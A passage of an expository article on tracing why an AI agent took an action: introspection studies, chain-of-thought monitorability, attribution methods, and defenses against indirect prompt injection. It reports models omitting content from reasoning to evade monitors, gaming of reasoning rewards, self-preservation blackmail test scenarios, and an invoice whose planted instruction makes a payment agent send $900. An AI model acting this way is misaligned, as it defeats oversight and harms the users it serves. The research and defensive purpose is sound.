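Afendulev and colleagues tried to separate the two possibilities by keeping a false document in place and changing the instructions, which either told the model to trust the document or warned that it might be wrong. They kept only the facts for which both the model's answer and its report switched as expected, 48% of the facts for one model and 78% for the other. A direction fitted to this contrast also changed reports. However, the answers changed along with the instructions, so the direction may partly reflect the difference between answers such as "Tokyo" and "Paris". The researchers conclude that the question remains open.

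The study also included only runs in which the original answer and report were the expected ones. This is sensible for testing what an edit changes, but it means the 100% figures don't measure how often source reports are right. The facts were simple, and the source question always had the same wording. A repetition with Wikipedia paragraphs gave similar results, with 97% to 100% of reports following the transplant, though again only for questions the models could answer from memory. Because the models could choose only between "context" and "knowledge", the study didn't test whether a model can tell D1 from D2.

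Given this mechanism, the developer should ask for the source at the end of the original conversation, before compaction replaces the old text with a summary. If the developer deletes D2 from the conversation before asking, the software reprocesses everything after the deletion, and the model forms a new trace of a run without D2. A model that sees only a pasted copy of the refund message has no trace of the original run and can only guess, as a person would.

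### What a real self-report requires

Researchers who study introspection in language models have tried to define when a model's statement about itself counts as more than a guess. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, adopt four criteria from Jack Lindsey, who ran influential experiments on Anthropic's Claude models: accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation. For source reports, three requirements matter most:

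- The report is accurate, so if the model names D2, the figure did come from D2.
- The report is causally grounded, so if the figure had come from D1, the model would have named D1.
- The model has access that an outside observer lacks, so its reports are right more often than those of someone who reads the same text.

Afendulev and colleagues have good evidence that a model's source reports depend on an internal state, but we still don't know whether that state depends on the source the model actually used. The rule in the table suggests that the reports might not meet the third requirement, at least on material this simple.

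Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call the third requirement privileged access and add a stricter one, second-order computation. The model must have an internal state that represents another internal state, not one that merely varies with it. They compare this with a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number gets too large. The rule could be highly reliable without monitoring anything in their sense. A developer who wants to know where a figure came from could still use such a rule, so the stricter requirement matters more for claims about self-awareness than for tracing a refund.

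In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) don't accept a model's description of the process behind its own creative writing as introspection, but they do accept, as a minimal case, a model correctly inferring its temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. "I checked the refund policy carefully before deciding" sounds more like the creative-writing case, since a model can learn to write such sentences from customer-service emails.

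### Can models report on themselves?

The experiment closest to the refund question concerns conflicts between a model's memory and a document. An earlier team had used a model's internal values to measure how strongly it held the remembered answer and the document's answer. After seeing 30 labeled examples, the model had to predict these strengths, sorted into three levels. It had some success, which the team took as a sign of introspection.

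Singh and colleagues gave the same task to a simple classifier that received only two names from each question, such as "France" and "Rome", as the model represents them before its first layer. The classifier received neither the document nor any indication of a conflict. For the remembered answer, it was right 50% of the time, compared with 46% for Llama 3 70B, and 57% of the time, compared with 48% for Gemma 3 27B. Its training on up to 450 examples gave it an advantage, but the result shows that the task doesn't require introspection. Singh and colleagues suspect that the cue is how common the names are. A model could similarly often be right by guessing that the capital of France came from memory and a small shop's refund period came from a document.

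In most other tests, researchers add a vector for some concept to the model's residual stream, leave the text unchanged, and ask whether the model detects the change. Lindsey found that Claude models sometimes do. Singh and colleagues added a third condition, in which they left the model's internal values alone but used a prompt telling it to be obsessed with a concept. Two of the models that had seemed to detect internal changes, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, often reported an internal change in this condition too. They also couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart when given the option, so they may have detected only that something was odd.

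Zou and colleagues designed a task that is harder to explain this way. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text, or at none, and the model had to say which. Three models were right 44% to 66% of the time, averaged over six ways of labeling the positions, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. The researchers also found the attention heads responsible. One group, the "gate heads", influences whether the model reports a change at all. One or two "router heads" in a later layer help to select the position, and when the researchers pointed these at another position, the models most often named that one. This is good evidence of causal grounding, but the researchers had chosen the injection settings and concepts that worked best, and with shuffled digits as labels, Llama 3.1 8B correctly reported no change in only 13% of runs with no injection.

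Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, asked how hard such a task is. They altered OLMo 3 32B's internal representation of one of nine sentences at several stages of its training. Early on, a linear probe found the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of training, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. A probe did better than chance even in networks with random weights. Injections are evidently easy to detect, so a model that detects one may have no access to the subtler steps by which it chose a source. The model's score also fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when the researchers made the change a few layers later.

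That sensitivity may help explain the null result in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026). Ferrara altered eight open models with up to 15 billion weights and asked them whether anything had changed. Their reports were no better than chance (AUC 0.5007), although linear probes recovered the answer from the same internal values 75% and 95.8% of the time in the two models with calibrated interventions. A model fine-tuned to report such changes was nearly perfect. So a model can contain the information without reporting it, and training can help it report it. However, a trained model may base its reports on a signal that usually accompanies the right one. Rubin and colleagues cite a study that found this problem and reduced it by training on interventions.

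Results are more encouraging when models predict their own behavior. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models fine-tuned to predict their own behavior in hypothetical situations did so better than other models trained on the same information about that behavior. They had trouble predicting behavior that involves long outputs, such as writing a story, so the ability may not extend to agents with long records. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they tend to respond, without special training, although the ability varies between models and tasks.

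This suggests asking the shop's agent "Would you have paid the refund if D1 and D2 had been missing?" rather than "Where did you get the figure?" The agent's answer to the first question is a prediction, which the developer can check by running the agent without D1 and D2. The developer can't check the answer to the second question this way when both pages contain the figure.

### Reasoning written before the answer

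Unlike a source report, an agent's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, comes before the action and can help cause it. If the agent writes "the policy allows 60 days" and then pays a refund, the payment may depend on that sentence. But the model may in effect have already settled on a refund and written the sentence only because it was the usual thing to write.

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, checked whether the steps in a search agent's record fit together. They asked whether each query follows from the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning after a search makes proper use of the results, and whether the final answer appears in the last piece of reasoning. A Claude model judged the first two, and a text match decided the third. On HotpotQA, three agents with 7 billion weights, all trained by rewarding correct answers, had these results:

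| Agent | Query follows from reasoning | Reasoning uses search results | Answer appears in reasoning | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 81.7% | 56.4% | 77.4% | 43.3% |
| ReSearch | 80.8% | 58.6% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| DeSA | 25.6% | 16.0% | 48.5% | 42.4% |

DeSA answered correctly about as often as the others, but its reasoning rarely made proper use of what it had found. This pattern was stronger in a version of Search-R1 with an extra reward for correct formatting. It answered 43.6% of the questions correctly, but the answer appeared in its last piece of reasoning only 12.2% of the time. After receiving documents, it often issued its next query without discussing them, until it ran out of searches and had to answer.

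This agent may still have used the documents. They were in its context when it answered, and attention heads could carry a name from a document to the answer without any mention in the reasoning. An agent can also summarize D1 accurately in its reasoning and still take the figure from memory. Zhou and colleagues call their three measures "faithfulness", but the scores measure how well the texts agree with each other. None of them involves changing a document or a thought to see what happens.

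They also trained Search-R1 with small rewards for reasoning that uses the search results. Averaged over seven question sets, the share of reasoning that did so rose from 61% to 70%, and correct answers rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. The same small model assigned the rewards and measured this share, so part of the rise could come from Search-R1 learning what that model scores highly. When the rewards applied from the start of training, the share rose to 77% but accuracy was only 43.3%, which the researchers describe as gaming the reward.

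*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that rewarding reasoning for how it looks may make it a less faithful picture of how the model reaches its decisions. The same may happen when the reward covers only the final output, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output, and a habit of writing to please the reader can spread from one to the other. A shop that trains its agent to sound careful and policy-minded with customers may therefore get reasoning that mentions the policy whether or not it affected the decision.

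### Reasoning that models leave out

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitorability is a looser standard than faithfulness. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores reasoning on whether a person can follow it and whether it contains all the steps needed for the answer, and explicitly leaves aside whether the model took those steps. "The policy allows 60 days and the order is 45 days old" would score well on both measures, even though it doesn't show which page the 60-day limit came from.

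Written reasoning is still useful to a monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors catch more misbehavior when they read the reasoning than when they see only actions, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. But in December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make reasoning useful to monitors are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on the same tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

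One of these properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use.

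OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines where these two abilities come from. Models reason better without writing when pretraining has made them better at predicting text, and some architectural changes also help. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make it easier for a model to control what its reasoning contains. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more capable. Its system card for Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra's reasoning already reveals less about misbehavior than the reasoning of earlier models.

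The refund decision was easy. Comparing 45 with 60 takes a person a second or two, so even the earlier models had no need to write it down, and reasoning that doesn't mention D1 is hardly evidence that D1 didn't matter. A model's control over what its reasoning contains could matter more. If the system prompt tells the agent never to mention internal notes, a capable model might leave them out of its reasoning as well as its messages. An auditor reading that reasoning would then find no trace of a memory note that led to the refund.

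### When a stated reason deserves weight

The developer can test a sentence of reasoning in much the same way as a document, by changing "60" to "30" in the agent's reasoning, leaving D1 and D2 as they are, and letting the agent continue from there. If the agent now refuses the refund, its decision depends on what it wrote, and the developer can then investigate where that sentence came from. If it still pays, it may have gone back to D1 and D2, or the sentence may never have mattered. Because the edit also makes the reasoning conflict with D1 and D2, it is worth trying a version in which the reasoning and both documents give the period as 30 days.

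Sometimes the content of a reason identifies its source even if the model can't. Suppose that the 60 days run from delivery in D1, D2 doesn't mention a starting point, and the agent's reasoning includes "60 days from delivery". If the agent doesn't produce "from delivery" when D1 is missing, it almost certainly got that detail from D1, which is fairly good evidence that it got the 60-day figure there too. This inference doesn't assume that the model can introspect, because the investigator is tracing where the text came from, not relying on the model's account of its sources.

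When a model states an unflattering reason for its output, that is usually stronger evidence than when it omits one. Training that rewards respectable-looking outputs makes a model unlikely to write "refunds get high ratings from customers" unless something in its context or training led to it. A developer who finds that sentence should open the memory file. Finding only "the policy allows this" is weaker evidence that ratings played no part, since an agent might write that whether or not they did.

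The shop can measure how informative the agent's after-the-fact reports are. It takes a few hundred questions for which the context contains a supporting document and runs each with and without that document to see whether the answer depends on it. At the end of each original conversation, the shop asks the agent whether it would have given the same answer without the document. It then asks a different model, which reads the same conversation, whether the agent would have done so. If the agent is right 80% of the time and the other model 79%, the agent's reports contain little that a reader couldn't have guessed. If the agent is much more accurate than the other model, its reports are useful for questions of that kind.

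Nobody has published such a test for choosing between two pages that state the same rule. Until someone does, the agent's statement that it took the figure from D2 is little more than a reason to include D2 in the next experiment.

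## Tracing one action through an agent's record

So far the refund has taken only two tool calls. A busier session might leave this record, which researchers call a trajectory:

1. The customer asks for a refund on a 45-day-old order.
2. The agent searches for the refund rules, and the search returns D1.
3. The agent writes a note: "Refund period is 60 days."
4. The agent looks up the amount the customer paid.
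5. The agent searches for exceptions, and the search returns D2.
6. The agent writes, "45 days is within the limit, so I will refund this order."
7. The agent asks whether the money should go back to the original card.
8. The customer says yes.
9. The agent checks that the card is still valid.
10. The agent sends the request to the refund tool.

The agent moved the money in step 10, but it had probably decided on the refund by step 6. D1 could have affected step 10 directly or through the note in step 3. If an investigator deleted D1 and reran only step 10, that note would still be in the context.

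### Documents that act through notes and summaries

A summary can close the direct route. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that once the software has compressed an agent's history, later actions can draw only on what the summary kept. Suppose the software compacts the conversation after step 8, and the summary reads "Customer is eligible for a refund." At step 10, the context no longer contains either policy page or the number 60. A removal test on that context would correctly show that the refund depends on the summary, but it wouldn't show the developer which page to edit.

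The investigator has to go back to when the model wrote the summary, treat the summary as the output, and test which documents changed it. The action can depend on the summary, and the summary on a document, without the action depending on that document, so the last test should change the suspected document and rerun everything after it.

Some memory systems list each entry's ancestors for this purpose. In the running example of *MAP-Graph* (2026), a poisoned document becomes a memory, the memory becomes part of a summary, and the summary supports a risky action. The software can still connect the action to the document because each new entry inherits the identifiers of earlier ones. But an entry inherits the identifiers of every source the agent could see when it wrote the entry, so the investigator gets a list of candidates to test, including pages that had no effect.

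Such lists are easy to lose. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a memory system that merged similar notes and rebuilt their metadata from a fixed set of fields, silently dropping any information about origins that wasn't in those fields.

An investigator can also use the record without any reruns, by checking what the agent had written before a document arrived. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) applies this to stored memories. In its example, a coding agent receives a memory about adding a delay between retries and acts on that point at step 7. The assessment of the memory depends on whether the agent, at step 4, before the memory arrived, had already planned to add a delay or had only asked whether one was needed. Likewise, if the shop's agent had written "60 days" before its first search, neither D1 nor D2 could have been the original source of the figure.

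### Adding the record one piece at a time

Qian and colleagues score the parts of a record in the order in which they appeared:

1. Cut the record into components, each of them one message, thought, tool call or tool result.
2. Fix the action, show the model only the first component, and record the log-probability of the action.
3. Add the next component and repeat, until the model has everything that came before the action.
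4. Credit each component with the change that it brought.

They call this change the temporal gain:

gain(i) = log p(action | components 1 to i) − log p(action | components 1 to i − 1)

They then look for the important sentences within the components that gained the most. For a sentence s in component C, they calculate two numbers:

drop(s) = log p(action | record up to C) − log p(action | record up to C, without s)

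hold(s) = log p(action | s alone) − log p(action | record up to C)

Drop tests whether the sentence is necessary, and hold tests whether it is sufficient. A sentence's score is the sum of the two. The term for the record up to C cancels, which leaves the same formula as SelfCite's reward for citations. Since the record stops at C, a note the agent wrote later can't substitute for the missing sentence.

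In one of their cases, a family's financial assistant, instructed to be extremely frugal, advises a user to look for something cheaper than an expensive gaming laptop. The user buys the laptop anyway and reports a month later that it has saved money and brought in extra income. When the user asks about a $1,000 ergonomic chair, the assistant recommends it. The user's report had the highest temporal gain, and its highest-ranked sentence was about earning $800 with the laptop. The assistant had apparently generalized from one lucky purchase to the chair.

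Temporal gain depends heavily on order. With the earlier probabilities for the refund, and assuming that the agent's decision in step 6 raises the probability to 0.99, the first six steps score as follows:

| Component added | Probability of a refund | Temporal gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1, the customer's request | 0.20 | (starting point) |
| 2, D1 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| 3, the note | 0.90 | 0 |
| 4, the amount | 0.90 | 0 |
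| 5, D2 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 6, the decision | 0.99 | 0.10 |

If the first search had returned D2 and the second D1, temporal gain would have given D2 1.50 and D1 nothing. Shapley values average over all such orders, while temporal gain uses only the one that occurred. Using the actual order is defensible, since the agent did read D1 first. But by step 10 the model has D1, the note and D2 in its context and can copy the figure from any of them, so a gain of zero doesn't show that D2 or the note went unused. When the model needs two facts together, the one that arrives second gets most of the credit.

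The agent's own text can also receive the highest score. In another of Qian and colleagues' cases, a fitness coach agent recommends gentle exercises to a user who had earlier reported a knee injury. The highest score went to the coach's earlier reply switching to a safer plan, not to the user's report of the injury. A developer would still have to ask what caused that reply.

Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight records, seven of which they designed themselves. Five people marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and the researchers kept only the sentences all five marked. Drop and hold together ranked a marked sentence first 94% of the time, compared with 81% for leave-one-out. Those percentages correspond to 15 and 13 out of 16, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The labels also reflect only what people found plausible, and nobody checked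 them by changing the records.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, ran a much larger comparison on 1,349 records, in which agents had completed a task, done something unsafe or refused a request. A language model labeled the main cause of each action, with some human review. Temporal gain ranked that cause first in 36.9% of the records and leave-one-out in 53.7%. Combining their results for the three kinds of record shows where the difference comes from:

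| Position of the labeled cause | Records | Temporal gain | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly before the action | 511 | 45% | 92% |
| Further back | 838 | 32% | 30% |

All of leave-one-out's advantage comes from causes right next to the action. For causes further back, both methods fail about two times in three. This would be expected if agents repeat important information in their notes, because the repetition makes the original unnecessary. Leave-one-out also ranked 64% to 90% of the steps that carried out an unsafe action among its top three, but only 21% to 29% of the steps through which the manipulation had spread.

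### Redrawing a step and rerunning the agent

In all these calculations the action stays fixed, so the agent never gets a chance to do something else. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, tests a step by having the agent take it again:

1. Keep every step before the one under test exactly as it was.
2. Have the same model produce that step again from the same context.
3. Let the agent continue to the end, making all its later decisions afresh.
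4. Repeat this many times and count how often the outcome occurs.
5. Subtract the outcome of the original run, counted as 1 if the refund went through. The difference is the step's effect.
6. Do the same for the other steps, and pick the latest one whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero.

The last instruction may look arbitrary, but the method needs it. Suppose that the agent decides in favor of the refund 90% of the time, whatever wording it uses for its search:

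| Step redrawn | Refund rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2, the search | 90% | −10 points |
| 6, the decision | 90% | −10 points |
| 10, the request | 99% | −1 point |

Rerunning the agent from step 2 also gives it a new chance to decide, which is the only reason the search seems to matter as much as the decision. Step 6 is the latest step with a clear effect. Shah calls this the point of commitment, after which redrawing no longer corrects the run's outcome.

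The result depends on the number of reruns per step. With 100, an effect of one percentage point would normally be too small to detect, and the rule would select step 6. With 2,000, the interval for step 10 would probably exclude zero as well, and the rule would select the refund request. An investigator should therefore decide beforehand how small an effect is worth counting.

Picking a single step also works badly when harm requires two mistakes. Suppose that an agent made both of them in the recorded run, and that each step goes wrong with probability 0.3 when the agent takes it again. The probability of harm then depends on which steps the investigator leaves as they were:

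| Steps left as they were | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| First only | 0.30 |
| Second only | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the probability of harm falls from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing the second step alone lowers it to 0.30, an effect of 0.70. These effects add up to 1.61, although the two mistakes together can't account for more than 0.91. Under the latest-step rule, we would name only the second mistake.

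Shah therefore also calculates Shapley values, this time for steps instead of documents. Restoring one mistake when the other is absent adds 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21. Restoring it when the other is already there adds 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. Each step comes first in one of the two possible orders, so its value is

(0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455

and the two values add up to 0.91. In a simulation of this case, Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, about zero for a third step that played no part, and 0.909 in total.

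Simulations like this show that the software can recover a known answer, but not how well it works on a real agent with dozens of steps. Shah reports no such test. The demonstrations also use imitation tools, which is sensible because a real refund tool would pay the customer again on every rerun.

Redrawing a step tests the agent's choice but not the documents it was based on. When the agent repeats its search in step 2, it will nearly always get D1 again, so the table barely shows D1's influence. To test the documents, the investigator can replace the search results and rerun the agent from there, which Shah's software also allows. If both searches returned pages without the 60-day rule, the refund rate would fall to 20%.

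### Direct and indirect effects

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, examines a chain of four steps that is simple enough to solve by hand. The second step is a retrieval, which turns out favorable or unfavorable with equal probability. The fourth is a tool call, which follows the retrieval 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The outcome is the average of the two, with 1 for favorable and 0 for unfavorable. The first and third steps do nothing. In a run where both the retrieval and the tool call were favorable, three ways of measuring a step's effect give these results:

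| Step redrawn | Later steps redrawn too | Same random draws in later steps | Later steps kept as they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, does nothing | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, the retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3, does nothing | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, the tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The first column of effects is Shah's measure, which doesn't distinguish the useless first step from the retrieval. In the second column, the agent's later steps reuse the random draws of the original run, so redrawing a step that had no influence changes nothing. In the third, the later steps repeat what they did in the original run. This leaves only the retrieval's direct effect, −0.25. The other half of its effect passed through the tool call.

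Mahale applied Shah's rule to 60 runs of this chain, and it selected the tool call every time. In 52 of those runs, the retrieval had the largest effect when the random draws were kept the same. Mahale doesn't treat either result as a mistake, because the first method finds where the outcome became inevitable and the second finds which choice made the difference. In the refund case, a developer deciding which confirmation step to add needs to know where the agent committed itself, while one about to edit D1 needs to know how far back the influence goes.

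Reusing the random draws also has a weakness. In about one run in ten, the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval, so the retrieval's direct and indirect effects cancel. Its measured effect is then zero, even though its direct effect has a magnitude of 0.25. Mahale adds that a step that comes out the same on every redraw will always score zero, and that this score doesn't really measure anything. Mahale also worked out what is needed to reuse random draws in a language model's sampling, but tested this only on made-up probabilities.

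### Finding where a run went wrong

Most research on agents' records concerns failures. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) published Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures of systems in which several agents work together. For each failure, they labeled the "decisive error", the earliest step that would have turned the failure into a success if the agent had taken it correctly and the later steps had changed accordingly.

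Shah's rule picks the latest mistake whose correction would prevent the harm. In the example with two mistakes, correcting either one would prevent it, so Who&When's definition picks the first and Shah's rule picks the second. A method that scores perfectly under one definition would therefore score poorly under the other.

Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them. When language models were asked to find the decisive error, the best method was right 14.2% of the time. Shah still quotes that figure as the state of the art, but *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher ones. Five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic found the decisive step in 43% to 52% of the short records, which average 9 steps, and in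 25% to 39% of the long ones, which average 29. The long set apparently contained only 28 records, too few to rank the models reliably.

Some of the remaining errors may be acceptable answers. According to *DeFA* (2026), some records in the successor dataset, Who&When Pro, have more than one acceptable answer.

Zheng and colleagues also found that small models contain more information about the failing step than their answers show. On the short records, Qwen2.5 7B named the right step at most 14% of the time, while a linear probe on its internal vectors found it 48% of the time. But because the probe was trained on labeled records, it may partly have learned which kinds of steps the experts tended to blame.

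None of this helps directly with the refund, because the agent didn't fail. It followed the shop's rule, but an auditor may still want to know why.

### Asking about one part of the action

Liu and colleagues start from the auditor's question, and their method never reruns the agent. It works with small open models that stand in for the one that acted:

1. The software turns the question into an alternative action. For a question about the policy behind the refund, the alternative would be to hold off and keep checking the policy's conditions.
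2. A small model reads the record, followed by a multiple-choice question about what the agent should do next. The options are the real action and the alternative.
3. The software measures how strongly the model prefers the real action, and averages this over both orders of the options.
4. It uses gradients to estimate how sensitive the preference is to each token in the record, and gives extra weight to tokens whose meaning is close to the auditor's question.
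5. It combines the tokens' scores into a score for each step, with a correction so that long steps don't win by length alone.

The weighting in the fourth step is

token score = size of the gradient × exp(similarity to the question / τ)

where a smaller τ makes similarity count for more. Three models with 2 to 3 billion weights each produce a ranking. If all three put the same step first, the software reports it as the source. Otherwise, a somewhat larger model chooses among the steps that at least one of them ranked in its top three.

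Their benchmark, A3Bench, has 1,396 questions about the actions of two models. On 1,041 of them, the method found the labeled source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large models they asked directly. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (61.2% to 67.8% and 57.3% to 63.6%), and newer models might well do better than Sonnet 4.6. The results for the four kinds of question differ far more than the totals:

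| Question about | Liu and colleagues' method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The policy behind an action | 86% | 54% |
| How an earlier failure spread | 42% | 22% |
| Where a value came from | 37% | 68% |
| The source of unsafe behavior | 95% | 99% |

The method is weak at finding where a value first appeared. In 73% of its errors on such questions, it picked a later step that reused the value. For example, a customer asked a shop's agent to find her new address in her order history, and a tool returned the address, including the ZIP code 77242, at step 12. The agent used the address to change an order at step 17 and then to update her account. When the question was where the ZIP code in the account update had first appeared, the method picked step 17 instead of step 12. Neither gradients nor similarity of meaning indicates which mention came first. For the refund amount, searching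 the text for the number and checking the earliest match might be more reliable.

Liu and colleagues also tested temporal gain, and it did poorly. With one of the small models, it ranked the labeled source first for only 0.1% of the questions, though it ranked it among the top three for 42%. The component ranked first instead may have been an early one, since almost any sensible action becomes more likely once the model has read the task.

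The labels describe only the visible record, so some are debatable. Reviewers questioned 17.6% of them because another source was also plausible. If a figure appears in both D1 and D2, the label would go to D1 because it came first, even if the model copied the figure from D2.

Another result suggests the method responds mainly to the text of the record. For some records, the researchers could use the acting model itself, Qwen3.5 9B, in place of a stand-in. Some stand-ins identified the labeled sources better than it did, even though they agreed less with its actions. If the scores tracked what had influenced the acting model, that model should have had an advantage. The method is therefore most useful for quickly showing an auditor where to look. It takes about seven seconds per question and needs no access to the model that acted.

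### Comparing the three methods

Applied to the refund record, the three methods would probably give three different answers:

| | Temporal gain | Causal Agent Replay | Attribution by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it varies | How much of the record the model sees | One step and everything after it | Nothing (it uses gradients) |
| What it measures | How much each part raised the action's probability on arrival | How often the outcome still occurs | How much a stand-in model's choice depends on each part |
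| What it requires | The action's log-probability | Reruns with imitation tools | The record and small open models |
| Likely answer for the refund | D1, in step 2 | The decision, in step 6 | D1 for the rule, step 4 for the amount |
| Evidence that it works | Eight records, most of them constructed, and mixed results in larger tests | Small simulations | Labels based on the visible record |

These answers are compatible. D1 made the refund likely, the agent committed to it in step 6, and the amount came from the order lookup. A report that names a single cause would omit the other two.

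The methods also work well in sequence. Attribution by question can narrow a record of a hundred steps to a handful of candidates with little compute. The investigator can then change those candidates and rerun the agent, which is the only part that tests the agent's behavior. If the software compacted the conversation, the reruns have to use the contexts the model had at the time, because a reconstructed full record would contain documents that the model could no longer see at step 10.

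### When the agent's own reasoning is the reason

Under Shah's rule, the reason would be step 6, the agent's own sentence. Liu and colleagues would call that sentence an intermediate step between the policy and the payment. Which description is better depends on whether the sentence affected the payment and whether it added anything to what the documents had already determined.

Reasoning text can affect actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model received the prompt from one decision and the beginning of its reasoning from another, where it had chosen a different action. Across 396 such pairs, the model assigned an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that matched the transplanted reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the action that matched the prompt. Transplanting the first tenth of the reasoning had almost as much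 influence as transplanting the first nine-tenths.

But the model may lean toward an action before it writes anything. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict from a model's internal vectors whether it would call a tool. In some cases the probe could predict this before the first word of reasoning. When the researchers pushed the vectors toward the opposite decision, the decision changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning then often justified the new decision. Both findings can be true, since an early leaning could shape the first sentences, which could then influence everything that follows.

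Sentences in a model's reasoning also differ in how much they affect what it does. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) calls a reasoning step "decorative" if changing it has little effect on the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that in test scenarios where models resort to blackmail, the sentences they wrote about preserving themselves had little effect on whether they blackmailed anyone.

*Thought Branches* also found that editing sentences by hand had small and unstable effects on decisions, which is a reason to resample them instead. Deleting a sentence can fail too, because the model may soon write it again.

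If a sentence the agent wrote affects the action, the investigator can test whether it only passes on information from the documents by resampling the sentence with the same documents in context. Suppose the agent writes "Refund period is 60 days" nearly every time it has D1 in its context, and never without it. The sentence then passes on D1's rule, and D1 is the better answer to "Why 60 days?" Now suppose the order is 70 days old, and in three runs out of ten the agent writes "The customer has been patient, so I will make an exception." The agent could easily have refused with the same documents. No document settled the matter, so the explanation of the refund has to include that sentence.

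The investigator can also measure how much of a document's influence passed through a note. In this invented example, the refund rates come from three versions of the record:

| Period in D1 and D2 | Note in step 3 | Refund rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | "60 days" | 90% |
| 30 days | The agent writes a new one | 5% |
| 30 days | Kept at "60 days" | 70% |

Changing the pages lowers the refund rate by 85 points if the agent can write a new note, but by only 20 points if the old note stays. So 65 of the 85 points depended on the note, and the other 20 came from some other effect of the pages, such as the model rereading them in step 6. These figures are rough because an agent that had read "30 days" would rarely have written "60 days" in its notes, as the third version requires. Mahale recommends reporting how likely the agent was to produce the steps the investigator forced it to keep, and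 treating the split as uncertain when that probability is low.

A note can also introduce a mistake. If the agent misreads a 30-day rule in D1 and writes "60 days", the wrong figure began with the note. The developer should look at why the agent misread D1, because editing D1 would not fix the problem.

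## Telling evidence from instructions in a retrieved document

A retrieved document can affect an agent's action by supplying a fact that the user's task requires, or by containing an instruction to do something else. Suppose the shop has a second agent that pays suppliers, and an employee tells it to pay this month's invoice from the paper supplier. The agent opens the invoice, finds an amount of $480 and pays it. Now suppose the invoice also contains an instruction to send $900 to another account, and the agent makes that payment too.

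The $900 payment is an example of indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows an instruction that came from retrieved text rather than from its user. The attacker only needs a way to put text where the agent will read it, and doesn't need access to the model or to the user's messages.

A removal test can't distinguish the two payments. Without the invoice, the agent would know neither the amount due nor the other account, so both payments would be very unlikely. If each has a probability of 0.90 with the invoice and 0.01 without it, each gets a leave-one-out score of ln 0.90 − ln 0.01, or 4.50. The scores are correct, because the invoice helped cause both payments, but they don't show that the member of staff asked for only one of them.

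### Weakening the document instead of removing it

AttriGuard is a defense that tries to separate a document's facts from its power to steer the agent. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, describe how it checks each tool call before the agent's software carries it out:

1. The software keeps the agent's earlier actions as they were and rewrites the retrieved text. The rewriting preserves facts but turns instructions into reports. For example, an order to send a document becomes a statement that, according to the text, someone should send it.
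2. The model takes the same step again with the rewritten text.
3. If it proposes the same call, the user's request is enough to account for the call, and the software carries it out.
4. If not, the software blocks the call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

The rewritten invoice still lists $480 as the amount due, so an agent asked to pay the invoice should propose paying $480 again. It should not propose the $900 payment, because nothing in the request calls for it.

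Ideally, the researchers would measure what they call the control effect:

control effect = log p(tool call | record) − log p(tool call | record without the steering)

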